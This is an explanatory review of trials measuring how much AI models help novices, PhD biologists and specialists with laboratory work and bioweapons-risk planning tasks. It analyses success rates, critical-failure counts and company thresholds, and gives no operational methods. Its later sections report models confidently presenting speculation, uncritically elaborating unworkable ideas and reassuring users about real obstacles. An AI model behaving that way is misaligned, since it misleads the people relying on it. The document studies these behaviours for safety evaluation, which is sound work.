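People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The difference in cell culture was closest to significance, with 68.8% of people with AI succeeding, compared with 55.3% of those without it (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it, a significant difference (p = 0.025). Summaries of the trial therefore differ on whether AI significantly improved success in cell culture.

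The result for all participants is safer, because dropping people after randomisation can make the groups less comparable. Both p-values come from one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would give roughly 0.1 and 0.05. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each task involved a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks after the warm-up would require a p-value below 0.0125, and neither result meets that threshold.

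The AI group also completed cell culture about six days sooner on average, when people who never finished are counted as taking the whole study period. Successful participants typically needed three attempts with AI and four without it. AI therefore probably helped novices somewhat with cell culture, although the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but the last step of the cloning task. This result is less decisive than it looks, because the same people attempted all the tasks, and anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones. A few capable people in one group could therefore put it ahead at many steps. Some steps also required little skill, such as starting a task or requesting materials, even the wrong ones. A separate analysis of how far people got put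 the probability that AI helped them progress at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

### Why nine successes reveal so little

Active Site planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. So few people completed the tasks that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%.

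With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed about 13 successes (17% of its members) for a statistically significant result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%.

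The pilots' tasks were easy enough for many people to succeed without AI, while the core sequence in the large trial was so hard that almost everyone failed with or without it. Because of this floor effect, the results for separate tasks and steps are more useful than the main outcome, though they are less direct evidence of what it would take to build a virus.

The published rates also suggest that the AI group fell behind at cloning. Of the nine people in the control group who produced the virus, five also completed the cloning task. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus, but only four of them also completed cloning. At the control group's rate, about eight people with AI would have finished all three core tasks. Differences between such small groups could easily be due to chance, but participants did have particular trouble getting correct advice about cloning.

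### The pooled estimate

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive measure. They estimated that AI would make novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

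The figure of 1.42 applies to a hypothetical new task. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate is well above the observed ratio of 0.79 because the statistical model assumes that AI has related effects on different tasks, so better results on cell culture and RNA measurement raise the estimate for the whole sequence. This is a reasonable way to use scarce data, but the estimate would be misleading if AI helps with some tasks and hinders others.

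If 20% of novices could do a typical task without AI, the trial's central estimate implies that 28% could do it with AI, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The results are therefore consistent with AI slightly hindering novices, having no effect or more than doubling their success rate, though a threefold average improvement is unlikely.

In the written tests by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were right about 3.6 times as often as novices without it. That suggests a smaller benefit in the laboratory, but the two ratios are not strictly comparable. Novices without AI were right only about 5% of the time in the written tests, so the ratio could be very large. In the laboratory, 55% of the control group succeeded at cell culture, so the ratio could not have exceeded about 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded.

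### What forecasters had expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the outcome before the results were known.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 8% | 16% |
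| Virologists, median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, or multiply it by 2.25. The 95% confidence interval for the actual difference runs from 9.9 points in favour of the control group to 6.9 points in favour of the AI group, which excludes the predicted 15-point gain. But the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62, so it includes the predicted 2.25. AI could still have doubled the success rate, because the rate was so low that doubling it would add only a few points.

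Of the groups of forecasters, the virologists overestimated novices the most, even novices working without AI. People who have practised a technique for years may no longer notice how much skill it takes, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews with former weapons scientists also suggested. However, there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

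After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This modest change seems appropriate for a trial that ruled out very large effects but not moderate ones.

### How participants used the models

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models at all. About 40% never uploaded an image, though this figure leaves out images sent to Claude, which did not allow the researchers to export files. A photograph of unhealthy cells or unfamiliar equipment might have helped a model give better advice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show things that are hard to convey in text, such as how to hold an instrument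 or what healthy cells look like.

Wrong answers caused the most trouble in molecular cloning. Participants had to analyse DNA sequences and choose the right fragments and chemicals, and the models often got both wrong. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones. In its planning, Active Site had assumed that AI would help most with cloning, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%.

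This result suggests that novices in the laboratory are limited by more than practical skill. More than half of the control group managed cell culture, which depends heavily on technique and judgment by eye. AI seemed to help least with cloning, which required more analysis and was therefore closer to what models do well on written tests. At least part of the gap between written tests and laboratory work therefore came from the models' mistakes and the novices' inability to spot them. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts would have benefited more from the same models, but their trial included no experts to test this.

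Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used the models more were somewhat more likely to succeed at cell culture, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Struggling participants may also have asked more questions, so this comparison cannot show whether heavier use helps.

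Hong and colleagues examined whether AI's effect on cell culture in the trial depended on previous experience in biology. For each additional standard deviation of experience, the odds ratio for AI's effect was 0.68 times as large, which would mean that the least experienced people gained most. But the 95% confidence interval, from 0.34 to 1.36, also includes the possibility that the most experienced gained most. Since nobody had more than two weeks of relevant practice, the result provides little evidence about how trained biologists compare with novices.

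Differences in ability mattered at least as much as access to AI. In cell culture, AI was associated with 1.8 times the odds of success, while scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning was associated with 1.9 times the odds. RAND had reached a similar conclusion about its teams.

### Newer models and the prospect of a repeat

Hong and colleagues warned that their result might not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from the best available AI, and they did not claim that it would hold for later models. Newer biology tools make fewer mistakes in sequence analysis, which was the main difficulty in cloning, and novices are becoming more used to working with AI. Software that connects models to laboratory equipment could also help.

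After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that AI's scores on written tests have often risen faster than forecasters expected. The models of late 2026 are also far more capable than those in the trial, so the 2026 forecast of almost no change within a year looks cautious.

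British government tests had more worrying results even in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December, and Transformer covered it in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. According to Transformer, non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible plans for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, and the institute checked feasibility in a laboratory. Its internal studies also found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

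These findings do not necessarily conflict with Hong and colleagues' results. The fivefold gain is in writing plans, not carrying them out. Novices' success with AI does not by itself show uplift, because many of Active Site's participants succeeded at cell culture without AI.

Repeating the large trial with newer models would be the best way to learn whether the benefit has grown, but nobody appears to have published such results as of early December 2026. Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, proposes running such trials every six months in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026). The large trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. He thinks that finding good staff is a bigger obstacle than money, and that adding another model costs little once participants are in place.

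### The missing trial with experts

There still appears to be no published controlled trial comparing experienced biologists' laboratory work with and without AI. It is therefore unknown whether experts or novices gain more from AI in the laboratory, with either 2025 or 2026 models. Active Site has suggested extending its method to PhD students, and Righetti argues that researchers should begin piloting expert trials now.

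Trials that include experts would be harder to run. Righetti notes that experts are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. The same tasks also might not work for both groups, because experts may already score near the maximum on tasks that novices find hard.

The trial would also have to be large. It would need about 390 novices to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as big as the one in cell culture with a two-sided test. Detecting a difference of that size between novices' and experts' gains would take almost 1,600 people, if success rates varied similarly in both groups. Having each person work both with and without AI, as some of Zhang and colleagues' participants did, would reduce the number. But laboratory skills carry over between tasks, so someone who learned a technique with AI would keep some of the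 benefit after losing access to it.

### Professional scientists carrying out GPT-5's ideas

The closest evidence on professionals comes from OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025). OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to test whether GPT-5 could improve a standard cloning method on harmless material. GPT-5 proposed eight to ten changes in each of five rounds. Scientists tested them and returned the results, which GPT-5 used to plan the next round. It also proposed 13 changes to a second stage of the method in a single round.

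The best combination produced 79 times as many correct clones as the original method from the same amount of DNA. OpenAI repeated this final comparison three times. The first round of testing had measured each proposal only once, and many of the leading proposals for the first stage showed smaller effects when the scientists retested them. Most of the final gain came from a simple change to the second stage, while a more original idea for the first stage contributed a factor of about 2.6.

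The result shows that a model can contribute useful ideas to real experiments when skilled people do the work. It does not measure how much the model helped those people, because OpenAI compared two methods:

(scientists using GPT-5's method) − (scientists using the standard method)

Human uplift would instead be

(scientists improving the method with GPT-5) − (scientists improving the method without GPT-5)

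Scientists without GPT-5 might also have improved the method given the same time and number of experiments. OpenAI kept human judgment out of the process to measure what the model could do alone. Scientists free to choose among its suggestions might have done better by rejecting poor ones, or worse by rejecting good ones that looked strange.

Models had done badly at advising novices on cloning a few months earlier, but the two tasks were very different. Active Site's participants had to design the work from scratch and often could not tell whether a failure came from the advice or from their own technique. OpenAI's scientists started from a method that already worked and could carry out instructions reliably, so GPT-5 got clear feedback on which of its ideas worked. This comparison is consistent with experts getting more from a model in the laboratory than novices do, but it does not test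 whether they do.

Robots could eventually give novices some of the same advantage. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini directed a robot in assembling DNA, while a person supplied photographs and basic information. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran programs for laboratory robots and instruments, while researchers designed the experiments and operated the bench. Neither study compared people with and without AI. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), another University of Virginia commentary, argues that the obstacles Hong and colleagues observed would largely disappear if a novice could design an experiment with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The commentary calls for a controlled trial of that arrangement, in which the quality of the design would matter much more than the novice's practical skill.

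## Late 2025 to spring 2026: trials with PhD biologists

Between November 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic published trials of three successive models with people who had PhDs in biology but no expertise in weapons. Biologists with the newest model wrote significantly better laboratory protocols (detailed written instructions) than biologists with only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete one. On average, the biologists with the model did no better than the model alone. None of the trials included novices, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether experts or novices gain more.

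### From novices to generalist biologists

After May 2025, another trial with novices would have had little effect on Anthropic's decisions, because better results would have justified safeguards that were already in place. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the lower of its two thresholds, now called CB-1, and it applied the same level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as to Opus 4. It still needed to know whether a model had reached the higher threshold, now called CB-2, which concerns people with much more training.

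An earlier version of the company's policy described this danger as AI enabling a team with the skills of "entry-level PhD biologists" to approximate a world-class state weapons programme. Anthropic cited that description in explaining what its tests of Claude Mythos Preview were meant to measure. The participants were therefore generalists, who had scientific training that most novices lack but not the specialist knowledge that a model would have to supply.

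Anthropic interpreted its April 2026 definition of CB-2 as requiring a change as large as continuous access to a world-leading expert would bring. Under that interpretation, saving a specialist several weeks of work would not count. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, the definition already covered many models, because they made expert teams more productive. It also said it was uncertain how much the model might speed up weapons work by people who already had the expertise.

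### Protocols written with three models

The main task was to write a complete protocol for recreating a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the trial and its scoring, which included 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic gave each participant 16 hours to work, spread over three or four days.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with AI | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Biologists with only the internet | 11 | 6 | The same 6 |
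| Days available | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean critical failures with AI | 5.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Mean score with AI | 0.67, later revised to 0.61 | 0.52 | About 0.64 |
| Mean score without AI | About 0.34 | About 0.37 | About 0.37 |
| Ratio of scores | 1.97 | About 1.4 | About 1.7 |

Anthropic originally reported a score of 0.668 and 5.8 critical failures for the Opus 4.5 group. Dividing 0.668 by the reported ratio of 1.97 gives the control score of 0.34. If the control score stayed the same when Anthropic revised the other figures, the ratio would fall to about 1.8.

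The original ratio mattered because Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio above 2, or an average below 4.5 critical failures, would be an important sign of increasing capability. Opus 4.5's ratio of 1.97 fell just short of 2, but the trial was too small to distinguish between them. Even if scores within each group had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.6 to 2.4.

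For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the limit from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, which it considered more representative of the obstacles people would face in a laboratory. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old limit but was far above the new one. Anthropic published the change before the Mythos Preview results, so the change was not a response to them.

The stricter standard is closer to the point at which people could produce usable protocols, so it also gives a later warning. If the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, a group averaging 4.5 failures per protocol would produce one with none about once in 180 attempts, and a group averaging 1.8 would do so about once in seven. In practice, some people probably have many failures and others few, so flawless protocols could appear sooner than these estimates.

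### Uneven improvement between models

Biologists with Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than those with the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic noted that the extra day may have helped the Opus 4.5 group, but both groups had the same limit on working hours. Chance is another plausible explanation. If the number of failures had a standard deviation of 2.5 within each group, the difference of one failure would have a standard error of about 1.1.

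Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 may also have been about equally useful. They scored 47.7% and 48.3% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while Mythos Preview scored 57.4%. The protocol results show a similar pattern, with no clear improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and a larger one with Mythos Preview. Under the same assumption about variation, the improvement of 2.3 failures from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview would be about two standard errors, which is at the edge of statistical significance.

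The ratio of scores fell from 1.97 for Opus 4.5 to about 1.7 for Mythos Preview, which suggests a different trend. Part of the fall comes from a higher control score. The Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview ratios depend on the same six people, so if those six happened to be unusually weak, both models would look more helpful than they were. If the standard deviation were 0.15 in each group, the interval for Mythos Preview's ratio would run from about 1.2 to 2.5.

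Anthropic reports that biologists in the same series of trials averaged 9.6 critical failures with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 8.4 with Opus 4. Mythos Preview was released 14 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and biologists using it averaged less than half as many critical failures. Some of this improvement may come from longer deadlines, because the Opus 4 group had only two days.

### Biologists compared with the model alone

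Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols without a human partner but with additional tools. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists' 4.3. All five scored at least as high overall as the median protocol from the biologists who used the model, and the best ranked at the 83rd percentile.

The biologists apparently added little to what the model could produce alone. Their best protocol had two critical failures, but nearly all the others had at least four, and the model's own had three to five. However, five protocols are a small sample, and the biologists and the model may have failed at different points despite the similar totals.

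The model alone avoided about 78% of the possible failures, and biologists with the model avoided 76%. The biologists may have corrected some of the model's errors but lost some of its correct answers. According to the formula for that case, if they corrected a quarter of its errors, they also spoiled about 9% of what it got right. Alternatively, they may have changed very little of the model's work.

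This matters for the early expert advantage, which may have depended on experts noticing mistakes that novices missed. If neither group improves on the model and both end up at its level, *m*, the difference between their gains is

(*m* − experts without AI) − (*m* − novices without AI) = novices without AI − experts without AI

The result is negative because experts score higher without AI. Novices would gain more than experts, by exactly the original gap between the two groups. But they would have to use the model well enough to reach its level, which the novices Zhang and colleagues studied often failed to do.

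### Plans without a published method

Two other trials required more original work than the virus protocol, which was difficult but had a published method. In the first, Anthropic divided 20 molecular biologists with PhDs into a group with Claude and a group with only the internet. The biologists had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on novel biological workflows.

The group with AI scored about twice as high on average, but the graders did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. AI therefore did not bring generalists to the level of world-class experts, which is what the trial was designed to detect. Opus 4.6 was not significantly better than Opus 4.5.

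For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked ten PhD biologists to develop detailed scenarios for a biological catastrophe, again within 16 hours. Anthropic would have considered the model's capability notable if graders judged even one plan both credible and substantially improved by the model, provided the results also stood out from those of earlier models. No plan met both conditions. Specialists found technical gaps in the best plans, and the graders considered the results similar to those for earlier models.

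The model repeatedly developed participants' unworkable ideas without questioning them. This can make a plan longer and more detailed without making it more likely to work. A specialist might abandon such an idea at the start, while a generalist could spend many hours working on it.

The trial has two limits as a measure of uplift. Anthropic does not mention a control group, so graders had to judge the model's contribution without seeing what similar people wrote unaided. The sample was also too small to rule out occasional success. If one in ten such biologists could write a credible plan with the model, a group of ten would still produce none about 35% of the time.

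### Specialists' reviews of Mythos Preview

More than a dozen specialists, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, also tested Mythos Preview. They rated its uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Only two biology specialists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4.

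Anthropic treated a median rating of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability. For CB-2, at least a third of the specialists, and no fewer than three, would have had to give the highest rating. The reviews therefore suggested that the model could provide useful existing knowledge, but not that it could replace the best experts.

Like other ratings given without a control group, these are a poor guide to the size of the uplift. A rating of 2 also cannot be assumed to apply to other users. Advice that only saves a specialist time might let a less experienced person do something entirely new, or it might be useless to someone who cannot fill in its gaps.

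The specialists praised the model for compressing weeks of reading across several disciplines into one session. But it tended to propose complicated approaches where simpler ones would have worked, and it presented speculation as confidently as established facts. One reviewer wrote that some of its technical suggestions "would actually guarantee failure".

Mythos Preview was stronger on a narrower technical problem. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, had it analyse and design RNA sequences in a short task that 57 skilled people had also attempted. Working alone, it did better on average than at least three quarters of them. Its main weakness in the reviews was therefore judgment about which approaches were worth pursuing, more than technical skill in general.

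Specialists could supply that judgment. Anthropic reported that they consistently constructed largely feasible scenarios, while none of the ten generalists produced one without critical shortcomings. It described the model as "a powerful force-multiplier of existing capabilities". The results show that specialists still achieve more with AI than generalists do, but not that they gain more from it, since Anthropic says experts already have access to credible routes to catastrophic harm. The grading also differed, with specialists rating the feasibility of plans they had developed with the model and outside graders assessing the generalists' plans.

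In an earlier review, expertise still seemed to help people get more from a model. A bioengineering and biosecurity specialist spent two days with Opus 4.5 and, unlike with previous models, judged some of its creative ideas credible. According to Anthropic, the specialist found that the model made fewer critical errors when an expert questioned it. Anthropic called the results a preliminary warning sign.

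### Help where the user knows least

Several specialists independently concluded that Mythos Preview was most helpful in areas the user knew least about. If true, this suggests that novices should gain more than experts. But one reviewer warned that people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field, which might partly explain the impression.

Both could be right. The next table uses invented figures for one biologist working with a model that answers 80% of questions correctly. She is better at noticing its errors in her own field than in a neighbouring one.

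| | Own field | Neighbouring field |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 80% | 30% |
| Share of the model's errors she corrects | 75% | 25% |
| Correct with AI | 95% | 85% |
| Actual gain | 15 points | 55 points |
| Errors she does not notice | 5% | 15% |
| Gain if she assumes every answer is now right | 20 points | 70 points |

On individual questions, the biologist does gain more from the model in the neighbouring field than in her own, though unnoticed errors make the difference look larger than it is. On a project that requires ten correct answers in a row, she gains more in her own field, where the model raises her chance of success from about 11% to 60%, compared with a rise from almost zero to 20% in the neighbouring field.

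Some experimental evidence supports the reviewer's warning. In Esvelt's study of an earlier Claude model, most biologists accepted a confident but false claim about a problem outside their specialty. The reviewers of Mythos Preview were also comparing fields they knew well with fields they knew less well. Even in an unfamiliar field, a virologist knows how experiments fail and what a reliable source looks like, so these comparisons may not apply to people without scientific training.

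### The UK AI Security Institute's results

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had studied people without a scientific background. In December 2025, it reported that those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Zhang and colleagues found a similar overall odds ratio, 4.16, for novices on other biology tasks.

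The success rate itself must have risen less than the almost fivefold that Transformer reported. If 10% of people succeeded without AI, multiplying their odds by 4.7 would raise the rate to 34%, which is 3.4 times as high. If 30% succeeded without it, the rate would rise to 67%, which is 2.2 times as high. The institute did not publish the underlying rates or the number of participants.

It scored protocols out of 10 and treated any protocol below 5 as infeasible because it lacked an essential component. Researchers tested selected AI-generated protocols in a laboratory to check the scoring. The pass mark may have been easier to reach than the standard in Anthropic's trials, where even PhD biologists failed to produce a complete protocol.

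The institute's evidence on experts comes from comparing them with models working alone. On open-ended biology questions, PhD-level experts scored 38%, and the best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%. The gap was wider on biology questions about solving problems in the laboratory, where experts scored 44% and the most advanced models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%.

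Experts therefore had plenty of room to improve by using a model, but UK AISI did not report how much they improved.

The institute also tested models on questions based on photographs of laboratory problems a novice might meet. Until mid-2025, the models' answers were much worse than the advice a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could give, but then models outperformed experts for the first time. Many novices in the large laboratory trial that summer may not have benefited from this improvement, because about 40% of those with AI had no recorded image uploads.

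In the institute's own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at hard tasks. The report gives no success rates or comparison with people who had no model, so the size of the benefit is unknown. More motivated or capable people may also have asked more questions, which could explain some of the association. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (October 2026) covers newer biology research but tests AI agents rather than how much people gain from them.

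### What the biologists' results imply for novices

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 in separate trials of novices and PhD biologists. Anthropic reported that biologists' scores on the virus protocol rose from about 27% to 50% with Opus 4, a ratio of 1.82. The ratio for novices planning how to acquire a weapon was 2.53. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratios were 1.32 for biologists and 1.53 for novices.

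Novices gained more than biologists with both models, but the two groups had different tasks. Without AI, novices scored 25% and biologists 27%. Since the biologists knew much more, their task was almost certainly harder. Novices might have gained much less from Opus 4 on the virus protocol, and biologists might have scored close to the maximum on the novices' task even without AI.

The biologists' failure to write a complete protocol makes it unlikely that many novices could have done so with the same models, since novices are less equipped than people with PhDs to find and repair the remaining errors. Their failure is weaker evidence that novices would have done much worse than the biologists. A novice who let Mythos Preview do the work might have had about four critical failures, roughly the biologists' average. However, Anthropic's staff set up the model's tools and refined its instructions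 for those solo runs, and a novice working alone might not have managed that.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' conversations with the models in the 2025 laboratory trial and confirmed that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This suggests that better models could make novices less dependent on their own judgment, but the analysis did not test whether novices using the 2026 models would succeed in the laboratory.

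## June to December 2026: generalists against specialists

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, specialists using the model produced largely feasible plans, while generalist biologists did not. But in June 2026, Anthropic reported that two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams in a planning exercise with the newer Claude Mythos 5. The company took this as a sign that access to the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

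The exercise was too small to establish that, but it makes a large remaining advantage for specialists unlikely on that task. Specialists did slightly better in a September repeat, and other tests from the same months suggest that expertise still helps people get more from a model, especially in open-ended work.

### The crop-disease exercise

Each of the six teams had one biologist with a PhD and one expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to design a strategy for protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease that resisted an existing type of treatment. The strategy had to take a new approach and cover the whole process. Independent experts graded it for scientific quality and feasibility. Because the task was defensive, refusals were unlikely to interfere, and the teams could use the final version of Mythos 5.

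Anthropic considered this the strongest sign from any single test that the model might have reached CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds, which concerns whether AI can replace scarce specialists. But six teams can produce a striking ranking by luck. If generalists and specialists were equally good, a generalist team would come first with probability 3/6, and another would come second with probability 2/5:

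3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5

Generalists would therefore take the top two places by chance 20% of the time, and so would specialists, so one group or the other would take both places in 40% of such exercises. Even if all three generalist teams had beaten all three specialist teams, the result would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because one group or the other would take the top three places by chance 10% of the time.

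However, Anthropic claimed only that the specialists' advantage had disappeared, not that generalists were better. The next table shows how often generalists would take the top two places if specialists still had an advantage, assuming that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups.

| Specialists' true advantage | Chance that generalists take the top two places |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
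| Half a standard deviation | 9% |
| One standard deviation | 3% |

The result is almost seven times as likely if specialists have no advantage as if they lead by a full standard deviation, so it is fairly good evidence against a large lead. But it is only about twice as likely with no advantage as with a lead of half a standard deviation, so the exercise doesn't show whether Mythos 5 removed the specialists' advantage or only reduced it.

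The set-up may also have favoured the generalists. Specialists know the established ways of controlling a disease, and this knowledge was probably less useful in a task that required a new approach. Each team's result depended on its AI expert too, and with only three teams in each group, one unusually good AI expert could have changed the ranking.

### Why the exercise does not measure differential uplift

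Every team had Mythos 5, so the exercise measured only the gap between the groups when both use AI. That gap has two parts:

(specialists with AI − generalists with AI) = (specialists without AI − generalists without AI) + (specialists' uplift − generalists' uplift)

If generalists and specialists perform equally well with AI, generalists must have gained more from it, by the size of the lead specialists had without it. No teams worked without AI, so we don't know how large that lead was, or whether there was one.

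The answer also depends on how much time people without AI would have had. The graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI, averaging 72.5. Both groups would probably have achieved little in 16 hours without AI, but specialists might have done far better over several months. The next table gives invented scores out of 10 for both comparisons.

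| | Without AI, 16 hours | Without AI, four months | With AI, 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Specialists | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Compared with 16 hours of unaided work, both groups gain 6 points, and specialist knowledge made no difference that the model could remove. Compared with four months of unaided work, generalists gain 3 points, while specialists save time but gain no points. The second comparison is more relevant to CB-2, because a well-resourced team trying to develop a weapon would have months or years.

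The estimate of 72.5 days is uncertain because the graders based it only on the finished plans, and nobody timed a team without the model. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the estimate implies that the teams worked about 36 times as fast as they would have without AI, or 18 times if the graders were thinking of one person working alone.

### The September repeat

Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise, repeated it with Claude Mythos 5.1, this time using two specialist teams and three generalist teams. Anthropic reported that the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. The best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure and received the highest score for innovation.

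Frontier Design Group concluded that generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise, while specialists kept a modest edge. Anthropic agreed, and said specialists were better at spotting minor technical problems and directing the model towards alternatives. For example, they noticed that several of the proposed resistance genes acted on connected pathways, so combining them involved a trade-off. This was not in the model's output.

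The graders' difficulty in telling the groups apart is more useful than the ranking. If the groups were equally good, specialists would have the higher average half the time, so a marginal lead is not evidence that they were better. But the graders' difficulty is only weak evidence of equal quality, because they had just five plans to compare and Mythos 5.1 may have made the plans read alike even if they were not equally sound.

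The two exercises together still leave the difference between generalists and specialists very uncertain. If their results averaged out to no difference and scores varied equally in both groups, the 95% confidence interval would run from a specialist lead of about 1.2 standard deviations to a generalist lead of the same size. Frontier Design Group would need about 31 teams of each kind to narrow the interval to half a standard deviation in either direction.

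Seven of nine participants in September thought they could not have completed the task at all without the model. If they were right, a trial comparing the groups' gains would have to give the unaided teams much more than 16 hours.

### Chemists with different levels of expertise

Anthropic's chemical tests of Mythos 5 had different results from the crop exercise. Chemical weapons specialists who tested the model rated its help at or near the level of a specialist, and occasionally close to that of a world-leading expert. PhD chemists without that background mostly rated its help as moderate, though they felt it had made up for expertise they lacked. Anthropic concluded that the model performed better on scientific tasks when users had more scientific expertise and were more skilled at drawing out its abilities.

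Anthropic's 0-to-4 scale for uplift mainly rates the quality of the information the model provides. Suppose an expert could reach level 2.5 alone and gets help at level 3, while a less specialised chemist could reach only 0.5 alone and gets help at level 2. The expert receives better help but gains only half a point, while the other chemist gains 1.5. The tests therefore suggest that experts can get better information from the model, but not that it improves their work more.

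Only the less specialised chemists had a control group, which was three people with internet access alone. Anthropic reported "significant uplift" for the seven who had the model, but gave no scores. If it meant statistically significant, the gain must have been very large, because a two-sided rank test would require the chemists with the model to score higher in at least 20 of the 21 possible pairings between the two groups. Anthropic may have meant only that the gain was substantial.

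The model's mistakes help explain why expertise mattered. It made arithmetic errors and gave different estimates of the same quantity when people asked again. Its answers sounded equally confident whether a figure came from a source or was made up, and users could tell the difference only by working out the figures themselves. Someone without training in chemistry usually can't do that, while a trained chemist can, though the checking uses up some of the time the model saved.

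The less specialised chemists' plans were plausible on paper, but they depended on untested physical assumptions and on increases in scale that the model could not work out. Its general instructions for larger quantities would also have needed trained chemists to carry them out. The need for expertise might therefore become apparent only after a plan was written.

These chemists resemble the generalist biologists in Anthropic's other trials more than novices, and the pattern in chemistry may not hold in biology.

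### The STEM fellows and the errors users carried forward

In September, Anthropic for the first time asked its STEM fellows, an in-house group with scientific and technical expertise, to test a model for weapons risks. The fellows received instructions similar to the experts' and used Mythos 5.1 to plan how to develop a novel or enhanced weapon. The model contributed substantially to their designs, but their plans were only marginally feasible because they left significant gaps in the laboratory work and operations. Scenarios that experts developed with the model were largely feasible.

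As with Mythos Preview, this suggests that experts still achieve more with AI, but not that AI helps them more. The experts rated their own scenarios, so if they rated them generously, the true difference is smaller than it looks.

The fellows found that the model challenged weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad ones, but they had to use their knowledge of their own subjects to ask questions that produced useful answers. Anthropic saw the same problem across its tests and wrote that "weak questions produce weak answers". This fits the idea that experts gained more from early models partly because they asked better questions.

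Anthropic also noticed, in the combined feedback from all testers of Mythos 5.1, that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them into their plans. The model's plans were often optimistic and its answers reassured users about real obstacles, but those answers changed readily when someone objected. An expert who doubts the first answer can therefore get a better second one, while a less experienced person may stop at the first.

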